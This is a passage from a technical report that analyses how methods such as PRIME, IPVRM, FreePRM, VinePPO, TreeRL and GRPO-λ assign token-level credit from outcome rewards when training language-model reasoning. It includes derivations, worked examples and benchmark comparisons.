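Subtracting qₜ₋₁ leaves the average update unchanged because qₜ₋₁ depends only on the prefix. With fresh rollouts and no clipping, the value variant trains on average towards r_o, as REINFORCE does, and the reward variant trains towards r_o + r_φ, a reward for the whole response, so the token-level part affects only the noise in the updates.

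The pen example shows how little token-level information remains. The next table, calculated for this report, uses the invented success rates from the first section, an exact implicit PRM with β = 0.05, and an outcome reward of 0. It treats each step as one token.

| Step | Implicit score | Advantage, reward variant | Advantage, value variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | +0.004 | −0.974 | 0.000 |
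| 2. 4 × 10 = 40 | +0.004 | −0.978 | −0.004 |
| 3. 60 + 40 = 100 | +0.007 | −0.982 | −0.008 |
| 4. 100 − 35 = 75 | −0.104 | −0.989 | −0.014 |
| 5. 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | −0.885 | −0.885 | +0.090 |

Summing over later steps gives the slip in step 4 almost the same penalty as the correct steps before it. In this example, PRIME's dense term is nearly as uniform across steps as the advantage in GRPO or RLOO.

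The benchmark results for the two variants are less clear than the training curves. REINFORCE averaged 36.0%, PPO with its own value network 35.8%, the value variant 36.6% and the reward variant 37.8%. The value variant's small lead over REINFORCE comes entirely from AIME, where it solved three more of the 30 questions. Without AIME, REINFORCE averages 40.8%, the value variant 40.0% and the reward variant 42.9% (calculated here).

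The value variant may simply have had a poor baseline, so this comparison doesn't prove that token-level scores are useless. A useful baseline should be close to the expected outcome, which is 0.60 at the start of the pen problem. But qₜ₋₁ starts at zero for every prompt and stays near zero in the example until the slip, so the value variant behaves much like REINFORCE with no baseline. The scale can also be wrong, because cross-entropy training doesn't keep the learned scores between 0 and 1. If the score of a bad prefix fell to −3, the value variant would multiply the gradient of the next token by +3, even though the answer was wrong.

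The reward variant indirectly supplies the baseline that REINFORCE lacks. For an exact PRM, r_φ(y) equals the outcome reward r_o minus a constant for the prompt, about 0.974 in the pen problem. Adding r_φ(y) to r_o gives about +1.03 for a right response and −0.97 for a wrong one, where REINFORCE gives 1 and 0. When both are scaled to give the same expected update, the average squared multiplier falls from 0.60 to 0.25 (calculated here). Some of the improvement over REINFORCE could therefore come from a better baseline, unless the training software already centred the advantages in another step.

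Two results suggest that a better baseline does not fully explain PRIME's gain. PPO's value network also provides a baseline, but PPO did not improve on REINFORCE. PRIME also improved RLOO, which already gets a good baseline from the other rollouts.

With RLOO, an exact PRM would add a second copy of the outcome reward. The average update would double in size but keep its direction, and AdamW largely cancels changes in scale. The gain must then come from lower noise, the length effect described below, or differences between the learned score and the checker's result.

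Such differences could be useful. The checker gives every right answer the same reward, while r_φ can rank one right answer above another. Early in training, the learned score is approximately

r_φ(y) ≈ β · ∇log π(y) · Δφ,

where Δφ is the total change in the PRM's parameters since the start, and the second dot is an inner product (worked here). The cross-entropy updates moved those parameters towards past right rollouts and away from past wrong ones. A new response therefore scores well if making it more likely would change the model in similar ways to making earlier right answers more likely. Seen this way, the dense term carries evidence from earlier batches into the current update. That evidence could be about mathematics, or about wording and format that happened to accompany right answers.

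A second derivation shows the direction in which the learned score pushes the policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses,

E[r_φ(y)] = β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_φ).

Raising this average moves the policy away from the reference model and towards the PRM, viewed as a language model (worked here). PRIME's learned score therefore has the opposite effect to the usual drift penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. This may help explain both PRIME's faster learning and its need for an up-to-date PRM.

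A direct test of whether the gain comes from differences between tokens would compare PRIME with a variant that gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on r_o(y) + r_φ(y) with a group baseline. If the two performed equally well, the gain would not come from those differences. The paper's four variants do not include this one.

### Does the reward-shaping theorem apply?

Reward shaping adds extra rewards during a task to help a system learn, but the system may learn to collect those rewards instead of doing the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of shaping that avoids this problem. This form gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the task's discount factor. Whatever the potentials are, the best policies for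 the original task remain the best. According to the abstract, any other added reward may lead to worse policies unless more is known about the task.

Cui and colleagues apply this result to PRIME. Each token score is qₜ − qₜ₋₁, a difference in potential with Φ = q and γ = 1. They conclude that the token scores speed up learning without changing the best policy.

The argument omits the previous section's condition that, with γ = 1, the potential must end at the same value, such as zero, for every response to a prompt. In PRIME the final potential is r_φ(y), which differs between responses. The token scores therefore change the objective from r_o to r_o + r_φ, apart from the effect of the baseline (derived here).

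If r_φ equaled r_o plus a constant for each prompt, adding it to r_o would only double the outcome reward and shift it by that constant, so the best policy would stay the same. An imperfect PRM can change the best policy. Suppose a right response has an outcome reward of 1 and a learned score of −0.3, while a wrong one has an outcome reward of 0 and a learned score of +0.8. Their combined rewards are 0.7 and 0.8, so training pushes the policy toward the wrong response.

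Setting the final potential to zero satisfies the condition. The added rewards from token t onward then sum to −qₜ₋₁, so the advantage becomes r_o(y) − qₜ₋₁, which is the value variant (derived here). The theorem therefore covers the version of PRIME that failed to help, but not the version that worked.

The experiment with the frozen PRM supports this account. Cui and colleagues attribute the frozen PRM's poor results to overoptimisation, as we would expect if the policy were partly training on r_φ. Shaping that meets the condition cannot make a wrong answer better than a right one, however inaccurate the potentials become, so an outdated PRM could slow learning but would not give the policy a false goal to exploit.

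Updating the PRM online limits how far the policy can exploit its errors. When the policy samples a wrong response that the PRM scores highly, the checker marks it wrong and the next PRM update lowers its score. This works only if the policy samples such responses often enough for the PRM to learn from them.

The claim that shaping speeds up learning also needs evidence from language models. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based rewards have the same effect as different starting estimates of value, so they can speed up learning or slow it down depending on how good those estimates are. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tests the method on a simulated running robot and notes that reports of faster learning typically come from grid worlds and other small systems.

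According to the survey, summing process rewards can also build up errors and let a policy exploit steps with falsely high scores, so PURE uses the minimum of the future process rewards instead of their sum. With γ = 1, the errors in PRIME's sum partly cancel. If the PRM gives one token 0.2 too much and a later token 0.2 too little, the total is still correct, and the sum is wrong only for the tokens after the first error, up to and including the second. An error that isn't cancelled makes the sum wrong for the token where it occurs and every token before it (worked here).

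### Does the baseline favour long or short responses?

The baseline bᵢ introduces a length effect because the formula subtracts it once for each remaining token. For a response of length Tᵢ and γ = 1, the dense term at token t is

r_φ(yᵢ) − qₜ₋₁ − (Tᵢ − t + 1) · bᵢ.

The number of remaining tokens depends on what the policy writes next, so this subtraction changes the average update. On average, the formula trains the policy to maximise r_o + r_φ − bᵢ · Tᵢ (derived here), which penalises long responses when bᵢ is positive and rewards them when it is negative.

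Early in training, bᵢ will usually be negative, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, whose responses cannot have a positive average learned score, as the previous section explained. With the exact PRM for the pen problem, right responses score about +0.026 and wrong ones about −0.974. If two of the other three responses are right and all three have 1,000 tokens, bᵢ is about −0.00031 per token. The first token of a 2,000-token response then gets an advantage about 0.31 higher than the first token of a 1,000-token response with the same outcome and learned score, which is a large bonus when a right answer earns a reward of 1.

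The average score can become positive later in training, as the policy moves away from the reference model and towards the PRM. The same formula then penalises long responses. If the reference is instead the policy that generated the rollouts, the average score tends to stay at or below zero, so the baseline continues to favour long responses.

This effect can also correct a bias in the learned scores. *LaSeR* found that the sum of log ratios rose with length in one model's solutions. If every token had the same score, subtracting the average would remove that trend exactly. The baseline introduces a bias when a response's total score does not grow with its length, as with an exact PRM. Cui and colleagues note that r_φ may contain a constant for each prompt and expect the leave-one-out baseline to cancel it. With the per-token average, the constant cancels in the whole-response total only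 for certain combinations of response lengths, such as when all are equal (derived here).

The paper's formula for GRPO with PRIME makes length matter even more. It divides each centred token score by the standard deviation of the responses' average token scores, then sums the results from the current token to the end of the response. The first token's dense advantage is therefore the response's length multiplied by the number of standard deviations its average score is above or below the group's mean. For a 1,000-token response one standard deviation above the mean, that would be 1,000 (this report's calculation), while the outcome term is usually close to 1. If the software used this formula without further rescaling, the checker's verdict would have almost no direct effect on the policy update.

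### How does PRIME compare with other methods?

Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates the value of a prefix by sampling continuations from it. They used each method to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the MATH dataset for 96 steps. PRIME reached 18.8% accuracy on the validation set, slightly above VinePPO's 18.4%, and was also ahead at each of the five earlier checkpoints. Training took 1.22 hours with PRIME and 13.94 hours with VinePPO.

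The other comparison was with DeepScaleR, a training recipe that raises the limit on response length in stages. The researchers used PRIME to train the same small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 330 steps with DeepScaleR's first-stage settings. The model's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 52.0%. The researchers estimate that DeepScaleR needed about three times as many steps to reach a similar training reward, but they had to read its curve from a published figure because the original logs were incomplete. PRIME used 447 GPU hours, compared with roughly 600 for DeepScaleR's first stage. DeepScaleR's first-stage model scored higher on AIME, the only benchmark with results for both, at 33.9% against 32.1%.

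In an independent comparison from February 2026, *rePIRL* reports better results than PRIME on mathematics and coding with two language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. *rePIRL* trains a PRM with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The baselines used their default settings where available and otherwise the same settings as *rePIRL*. The paper describes PRIME as a simplified case of its own method that lacks the importance weights used in training the reward and the constraint on the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. Either addition could explain the difference in performance, so the comparison does not show how much PRIME's token scores contribute.

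*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which compares PRIME with other methods on agent tasks, states that PRIME applies only to tasks with binary outcome rewards. But cross-entropy accepts any label from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of tests a program passes, so the loss itself doesn't require binary rewards. Rewards outside that range would need rescaling or a different loss.

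## Do implicit token scores fall on the steps that matter?

On a benchmark of human-marked errors, implicit PRMs find the first mistake less reliably than a PRM trained on human step labels. Their token scores might still track the chance of success, which is what outcome labels measure.

### From token scores to a verdict on a step

*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from the grade-school set GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. A scorer has to identify that step or report that there is no error. The scorer's F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on fully correct ones, so a scorer that never reports an error gets zero.

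If a fifth of first errors fall at the same step position, a scorer can get an F1 of about 19 without reading the solutions, by guessing that position 69% of the time and "no error" otherwise (calculated for this report).

An implicit PRM scores tokens, so the test needs a rule for using those scores to judge steps. Yuan and colleagues used the prefix rule, which adds up the scores from the start of the solution to the end of the step. Gao and colleagues mainly use the step rule, which adds up only the scores within the step. Both rules then apply σ to get a number between 0 and 1. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. A step falls below this cutoff when the sum is negative, whatever the value of β.

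With the exact implicit scores from the pen problem, both rules correctly pick step 4. They can disagree when the scores of earlier steps add up to a positive total. If that total were +0.2 and the slip scored −0.1, the total would stay positive, so only the step rule would catch the error.

With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, Gao and colleagues report an average F1 of 23.8 for the implicit PRM under the prefix rule and 25.4 under the step rule. The DPO version scored 23.2 and 27.8, respectively. All four scores are only slightly better than the blind guess above.

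### Training every prefix instead of the total

Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores to a mismatch between training and use. The loss constrains only the total score of a finished response, whereas ProcessBench tests scores for individual steps. ProcessBench solutions also look different from the training responses, which carry tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY. A low F1 could therefore come from misplaced credit, an unfamiliar format or both.

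Their alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log ratio but trains it at every prefix:

1. The policy writes five solutions to each problem and a checker grades them. The method keeps problems with both right and wrong answers, and takes one solution of each kind.
2. At each prefix, it calculates v, which is β times the average log ratio per token so far, with β = 10.
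3. It labels every prefix with the outcome of the whole solution.
4. The loss pushes v above a margin of +5 in right solutions and below −5 in wrong ones, and averages over all prefixes.

A line in a wrong solution gets the label 0 even if the line is correct. But the average label of a prefix over many solutions reflects how often the policy succeeds from that prefix, so the training target is related to the chance of success rather than to the line's correctness.

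The table gives average F1 under the step rule. EndoRM takes its token rewards from the fine-tuned language model itself, without reward training.

| Base model | EndoRM | Implicit PRM | DPO | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.2 | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 |

On the two smallest models, an implicit PRM trained on outcomes detected errors less well than EndoRM. IPVRM did best on all four models, but its lead over the implicit PRM fell from 13.7 points on the smallest to 3.4 on the largest. The mismatch may matter less for larger models, although four models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

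Most of the gain on Qwen3-0.6B did not depend on the margin, since IPVRM still scored 37.0 with the margin set to zero. IPVRM scored only 32.1 with the prefix rule, even though the loss trains prefix scores, probably because a prefix score also reflects the earlier steps.

On Qwen3-0.6B, giving early prefixes more weight raised the average F1 for locating errors to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving late prefixes more weight lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised accuracy to 46.5%. Locating an error and choosing a good solution are therefore partly different tasks.

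IPVRM's scores are not calibrated chances of success, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because training on one right and one wrong solution per problem changes the target. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time and succeeds 30% of the time from some prefix, the average label at that prefix is 63% (calculated here). A cutoff of 0.5 on σ(v), or equivalently zero on v, tests whether success is more likely from the prefix than from the start of the problem. This usefully removes the effect of difficulty. The margin then exaggerates small differences. The v that minimises the loss is about −3.5 for an average label of 45% and +3.5 for one of 55% (calculated here).

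The ceiling on rewards for right answers, derived earlier for implicit PRMs, is also severe here. When the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time and solutions are 500 tokens long, v at the end of that model's new right solutions averages at most 0.03, far below the target of 5 (calculated for this report).

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues suggest why an unfamiliar format could do so much damage. They calculate how one training step on a preferred and a rejected response changes the reward of a third response, assuming the language model's internal representations stay fixed. In an explicit reward model, the change depends on whether the third response's representation is closer to that of the preferred response or that of the rejected one.

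In an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two prefixes' representations multiplied by a coefficient. Pairs with the preferred response count positively and pairs with the rejected one negatively. If a is the new token after prefix s, and b is the training token after prefix u, the coefficient is

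ρ = 1[a = b] − π(a | u) − π(b | s) + Σ_w π(w | s) · π(w | u),

where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that "so" and "thus" each have probability 0.5 after both prefixes. Then ρ is +0.5 if the tokens match and −0.5 if they differ (worked here). Rewarding "so" in one solution therefore lowers the score of "thus" at a similar point in another.

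One of their experiments resembles the situation on ProcessBench. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions, and both kinds ranked about 97% of held-out pairs from the same source correctly. On mathematical solutions from another benchmark, which differ in surface form, the explicit models were 98.8% accurate and the implicit models 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Further tests indicated that neither the reference model nor the use of intermediate tokens' representations caused the gap.

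These accuracies are for complete responses, and Razin and colleagues do not test rewards for intermediate steps. The mechanism applies to tokens, because the sum splits into one part for each token of the new response, and each part is the change in that token's score (derived here). The accuracies do not carry over to tokens, because a total can rank two responses correctly even if it credits the wrong tokens, and a few strange tokens can distort a total whose other parts are reasonable.

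Sensitivity to exact tokens could also help in mathematics. In the pen problem, "65" and "75" are both plausible after "100 − 35 =", but a useful scorer has to give them very different scores. A reward model needs to respond to such changes and ignore changes of wording, but the log ratio does not itself distinguish the two.

### Other ways to learn step scores without step labels

IPVRM is trained on a set of solutions and the correctness of their final answers. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same information but trains an ordinary classifier with no reference model. It labels every step with its solution's outcome. The classifier divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for uncertain steps. For a step labelled right, the loss always rewards the probability of "right". It also counts the buffer's probability at random, with a chance equal to that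 probability. The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight because it is most closely related to the outcome.

FreePRM's average F1 was 53.0 when trained on all its data. With a fifth of the data, it scored 28.5 without the switch or the extra weight on the last step, 34.3 with the switch alone and 49.1 with both, so most of the improvement came from the extra weight. With 40%, 60% or 80% of the data, it scored between 41.7 and 46.4, below the 49.1 it reached with a fifth, so the method seems sensitive to details of training. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

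Sun and colleagues added the switch to stop the classifier from putting all its probability in the buffer, but their proof that it works misinterprets the sign of a gradient. By this report's own derivation, the expected loss approaches zero as the buffer's probability approaches 1, so gradient descent on that loss would push probability into the buffer. The switch might still help in practice if the gradient does not pass through the random draw.

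*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM without step labels or final answers. The method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and reads the probability that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to that sign. The score of a proposed first error is the sum of the log probabilities of the plus signs before the error and the minus sign after it. The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The PRM learns to propose error positions with high joint scores. Batches in which nearly every proposal is "the first step" or "no error" can get misleadingly high scores, so a penalty discourages them.

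This PRM had an average F1 of 48.4, compared with 37.2 when the same language model scored solutions separately without further training (averages calculated here). Sun and colleagues report 52.2 when they prompted the same language model to judge the steps and took a majority vote. The information about correctness comes from what the language model already knows about mathematics, so this result does not show that outcome rewards can supply it.

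| Method | Base model | Source of the training signal | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | Qwen3-8B | final answers | 42.2 |
| IPVRM | Qwen3-8B | final answers | 45.6 |
| FreePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | final answers | 53.0 |
| Unsupervised PRM | Qwen2.5-14B | the language model's own judgements | 48.4 |
| PRM with Math-Shepherd labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| PRM with PRM800K labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | human step labels | 56.5 |

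The base models and training data differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The low score for Math-Shepherd labels is surprising, because FreePRM was trained on the same dataset without those labels. One possible reason is that hard labels mark many flawed steps as good.

### Does poor error detection refute the method?

A scorer could estimate the chance of success perfectly and still do badly on ProcessBench. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, a perfect estimate starts at 0.3, so a cutoff of 0.5 may reject a correct first step. The step rule, with its cutoff at zero, can reject a correct step that only slightly lowers the chance of success. With an exact implicit PRM and β = 0.05, a step that lowers it from 0.80 to 0.79 scores −0.0006 (calculated for this report).

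Solutions that reach the right answer despite an error are another source of disagreement. They make up 3.5% of the right-answer solutions from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. But they cannot explain most of the shortfall. A scorer that found the first error in every wrong-answer solution and accepted every right-answer solution would have an average F1 of about 89 (calculated here from the benchmark's counts). Implicit PRMs score far below that, so they also fail on many solutions where the final answer is wrong and the step labels mark an error.

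A PRM that detects errors poorly can still select good answers. Gadetsky and colleagues used several PRMs to choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All the averages fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, including 60.1% for the cross-entropy implicit PRM. Two of the PRMs tied at 60.4%, although their F1 scores in Sun and colleagues' table are 31.5 and 56.5.

Evidence from training is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO. Average accuracy was 14.5% with outcome rewards alone, 13.3% with implicit PRM scores added and 16.3% with IPVRM scores added. This fits the view that better-placed credit helps, although the differences are small. Gadetsky and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a PRM trained on human-labelled data collapsed within 50 iterations, while training with their unsupervised PRM finished normally. They conclude that a PRM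 can be useful without locating errors perfectly.

A direct test would compare each token's score with the change in success rate after that token, estimated from sampled continuations. Gao and colleagues come closest. They cut MATH-500 solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each, and completed each of the 2,500 branches once. IPVRM's prefix score was higher for a randomly chosen successful branch than for a randomly chosen failed one 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.64). This could partly reflect how easy the problems were, because the comparison mixes branches from different problems. The change in score from the added token had a correlation of only 0.0226 with the outcome.

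That correlation is about one standard error from zero, but the test was too noisy to show that the token scores are useless. Even perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.02 with single outcomes if one token typically changes the chance of success by 0.01, or about 0.11 if the typical change is 0.05. Both figures were calculated for this report, assuming a success rate of one in three.

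A more informative study would score whole steps and sample about 200 continuations before and after each one, which keeps the standard error of the change in success rate to 0.05 or less. It would compare steps within the same solution so that differences in difficulty between problems could not produce the correlation. It would also have people label the same steps for correctness. No one appears to have published such a test for an implicit PRM.

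## How else can token credit be estimated from outcomes, and at what cost?

Sampling enough continuations with and without a token would measure its credit to any precision from outcome rewards alone, but doing this for every token takes far too much compute. Practical methods therefore measure credit at fewer points, reuse continuations across points, or replace continuations with a signal that takes less compute.

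### The price of measuring one token

Near a 50% success rate, the outcome of one continuation has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If two alternatives get n continuations each, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n). For an effect of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.025, so n = 0.5/0.025² = 800 continuations for each alternative. By the same calculation, an effect of 0.01 would take 20,000 continuations for each alternative.

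In a 10,000-token response, neighbouring tokens can share measurements, because the value after one token is also the value before the next. Measuring every prefix still takes about 8 million continuations averaging 5,000 tokens each. That is 40 billion tokens, or four million times the length of the response. Generating them would take about three months at 5,000 tokens per second, a high speed for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. Skipping nearly certain tokens reduces the total, but even if only 500 tokens were uncertain, the continuations would contain as much text as 200,000 full responses (calculated here).

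Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold. A token with a true effect of exactly 0.05 would pass only half the time, and up to about 455 of the 10,000 tokens would pass by chance despite having no effect.

A token's credit also depends on what the token is compared with. In the pen problem, writing "65" has an advantage of only +0.10 over the policy's average, because the policy usually writes "65", but an advantage of +0.80 over writing "75". Zhang therefore proposes that every study of credit state its reference action and how the policy continues from there, since different choices define different quantities.

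Training can tolerate much less accuracy than this, because unbiased errors average out over many responses.

### PPO's learned value model

PPO trains a value network to predict success rates instead of estimating them by sampling. The network usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, with a new output layer that produces one number instead of token probabilities. Training minimises the squared error between that number at each prefix and the response's final reward. The success rate is the prediction that minimises the expected squared error, so outcome rewards are again enough in principle.

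PPO turns these predictions into credit with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let δₜ be the change in predicted value when the policy adds token t, with the actual reward replacing the prediction at the end of the response. Without discounting, the token's advantage is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the sum reduces to the outcome minus the predicted value before the token, so prediction errors affect only the noise. With λ = 0, the advantage is the change in predicted value at that token alone. This is much less noisy but only as accurate as the network.

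Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested the accuracy of these predictions for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH dataset. They estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 continuations and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05. The value network's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text differs most from the training data.

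The network had looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. This is probably because much of that variance comes from differences between easy and hard problems, which a network can learn without learning to distinguish between two possible next steps.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Segment Policy Optimization* that each prompt is like a separate environment, and that a handful of responses per prompt is too little data to learn its values. Value networks may not always fail this way. Yang and colleagues find that most work on language models has dropped them and relies on complete sampled returns, so methods that learn from their own predictions are largely unexplored.

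### VinePPO: sampling from intermediate points

VinePPO keeps PPO's update but replaces the value network with continuations:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each problem.
2. The method divides each response into reasoning steps.
3. At each step boundary, it feeds the text so far back to the policy and samples K continuations, nine by default. Their average reward is the estimated value.
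4. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. Every token in the step receives this number.
5. The trainer updates the policy on the original responses and discards the continuations.

The average update is correct for any K, even 1, because each estimate averages to the true value. More continuations only reduce the noise.

In the accuracy test, VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference value 70% to 90% of the time, which is surprisingly high for nine samples. If the reference value is 0.50, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are off by more than 0.05. The high accuracy must therefore come mostly from steps where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, which are easy to identify from nine continuations (worked here). This fits Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that most steps barely change the chance of success.

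VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many steps with the smaller model and about a third as many with the larger, so it got there 3.0 and 1.5 times faster overall. It also needs no memory for a value network, which takes 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, including the optimiser's data.

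These speed-ups are relative to PPO. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO gave every method 64 training responses per problem but did not count VinePPO's extra continuations. For a solution of ten equal steps, nine continuations from each boundary add about 50 responses' worth of text. If the success rate stayed at 60% until the last step, these continuations would cut the variance of the multiplier on an irrelevant step from 0.24 to 0.053. Using the same amount of text for 50 more training responses would cut the variance about 50-fold by averaging (calculated here). VinePPO does much better when the outcome is settled early, because continuations from a settled prefix have the same outcome. It also saves computation by not training on the extra text. Still, its results do not establish that continuations use a fixed amount of computation better than extra GRPO rollouts would.

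### Sharing continuations in trees and segments

VinePPO discards most of the text it generates. Tree methods train on such text instead, by deliberately making rollouts share prefixes. In GRPO, rollouts share prefixes only by chance.

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, start with six responses to a prompt. In each one, the method finds the two tokens to which the policy gave the lowest probability, ignoring those near the end, and samples two new continuations from just before each. The result is 30 complete responses. The value of a step is the fraction of the responses passing through it that are correct. Its reward is

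[(value − average over all responses) + (value − value of the parent step)] / √n,

where n is the number of responses that pass through the step. The second difference is the comparison at a fork that ordinary GRPO never makes. Dividing by √n is a milder version of the division in λ-GRPO, and it too changes the average update.

Hou and colleagues compare the 30 branched responses with 16 separate ones because the two settings generate about the same amount of text. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B. The last three averages were calculated for this report from the individual scores.

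| Training method | Responses per prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate responses | 16 | 41.6% |
| TreeRL | 30 | 44.5% |
| TreeRL, no comparison with the parent step | 30 | 43.2% |
| TreeRL, no division by √n | 30 | 42.6% |
| TreeRL, trained on a subset | 16 | 41.3% |

With the same number of training responses, TreeRL had no advantage over ordinary sampling. Most of its gain appears to come from getting more training responses out of the same text, and less from the comparison at forks. The budgets were also only roughly equal, as the tree used 12% more tokens than the 16 separate responses in a sampling test with these settings. Hou and colleagues say that tree sampling runs about half as fast.

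Segment Policy Optimization instead saves computation by estimating value at fewer points. Its chain version identifies tokens whose probability was below a threshold, where the solution could have gone another way. It places a boundary after every five such tokens and samples nine continuations from each boundary to estimate the value there. The change in value across a segment becomes the advantage of its low-probability tokens, and a mask removes the other tokens from the policy-gradient term.

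With a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, this method reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. It was also more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Placing a boundary after every two low-probability tokens worked only slightly better than placing one after every five, but placing one after every 100 worked much worse.

But Guo and colleagues also added the mask to plain GRPO, and accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. The mask alone, with one score per response and no continuations, therefore produced 7.9 points of the 11.0-point gain. Removing the mask from the segment method lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, so measured credit and a focus on uncertain tokens seem to partly substitute for each other.

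When every token gets the same score, the mask can make helpful words rarer. Suppose the policy has written "100 − 35 = 75" and then writes an unlikely word, such as "wait", that raises its chance of success from 0.10 to 0.40. With a baseline of 0.6, that word's average score is still −0.2. The plain update corrects for this because likely words at the same point score even lower. The mask removes those likely words from the calculation, so training lowers the probability of the helpful word (worked here). Segment advantages reduce the problem because their baseline is the value at the start of the segment.

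For longer solutions, Guo and colleagues use a three-layer tree in which every node has six children. Each node's advantage is its value minus the average of its siblings' values, and all 216 complete paths can be used for training. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a 2K-token limit, and the tree method stayed ahead of GRPO throughout at equal running time. After further training at 4K, the results on MATH500 were as follows.

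| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Segment tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The tree method's lead almost disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish. The method mainly taught the model to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find, which is useful but different from solving harder problems.

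### Eligibility traces without a value model

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, try to recover PPO's finer credit without sampling or a value network. (Their method is unrelated to Sullivan and Koller's λ-GRPO.) They rewrite the GAE sum so that each change in value δₜ updates token t, and also the tokens before it with weights λ, λ², λ³ and so on. Reinforcement learning researchers call this fading record of earlier actions an eligibility trace.

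The rewriting is exact when δₜ is a real change in value. GRPO-λ has no values, so it uses GRPO's advantage A as δₜ at every position. On the first update after sampling, a token with n tokens left in the response, counting itself, then gets the multiplier

A · (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ).

The multiplier on A depends on the token's position but not on its content (derived here). With λ = 0.99, the last token gets A, the hundredth from the end gets about 63A, and early tokens in a long response get nearly 100A. If "75" and "65" occurred at the same position in two equally long wrong solutions, they would get the same multiplier.

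One of the paper's variants multiplies each token's term by 1 + λ + λ² + …, adding one power of λ for each position after the first. This gives the earliest tokens the least weight, the reverse of the main method. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that all their variants improved significantly on GRPO. If opposite weightings both help, the benefit probably doesn't come from identifying the tokens that mattered. Both weightings also make the reward term much larger relative to the drift penalty, which could itself affect training.

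The paper also states that the value at an unfinished prefix can fall below the prompt's value by at most the probability that the policy would have stopped before that point. This bound cannot hold for a single prefix, because the slip in the pen problem lowers the value from 0.60 to 0.10 even if the policy had no chance of stopping earlier. The bound does hold for the average over unfinished prefixes (derived here), but that average hides the differences that credit assignment is meant to find.

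The reported gains are more than three points on average across five mathematics benchmarks, and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Running time did not differ noticeably from GRPO's.

### Using the correct answer as evidence

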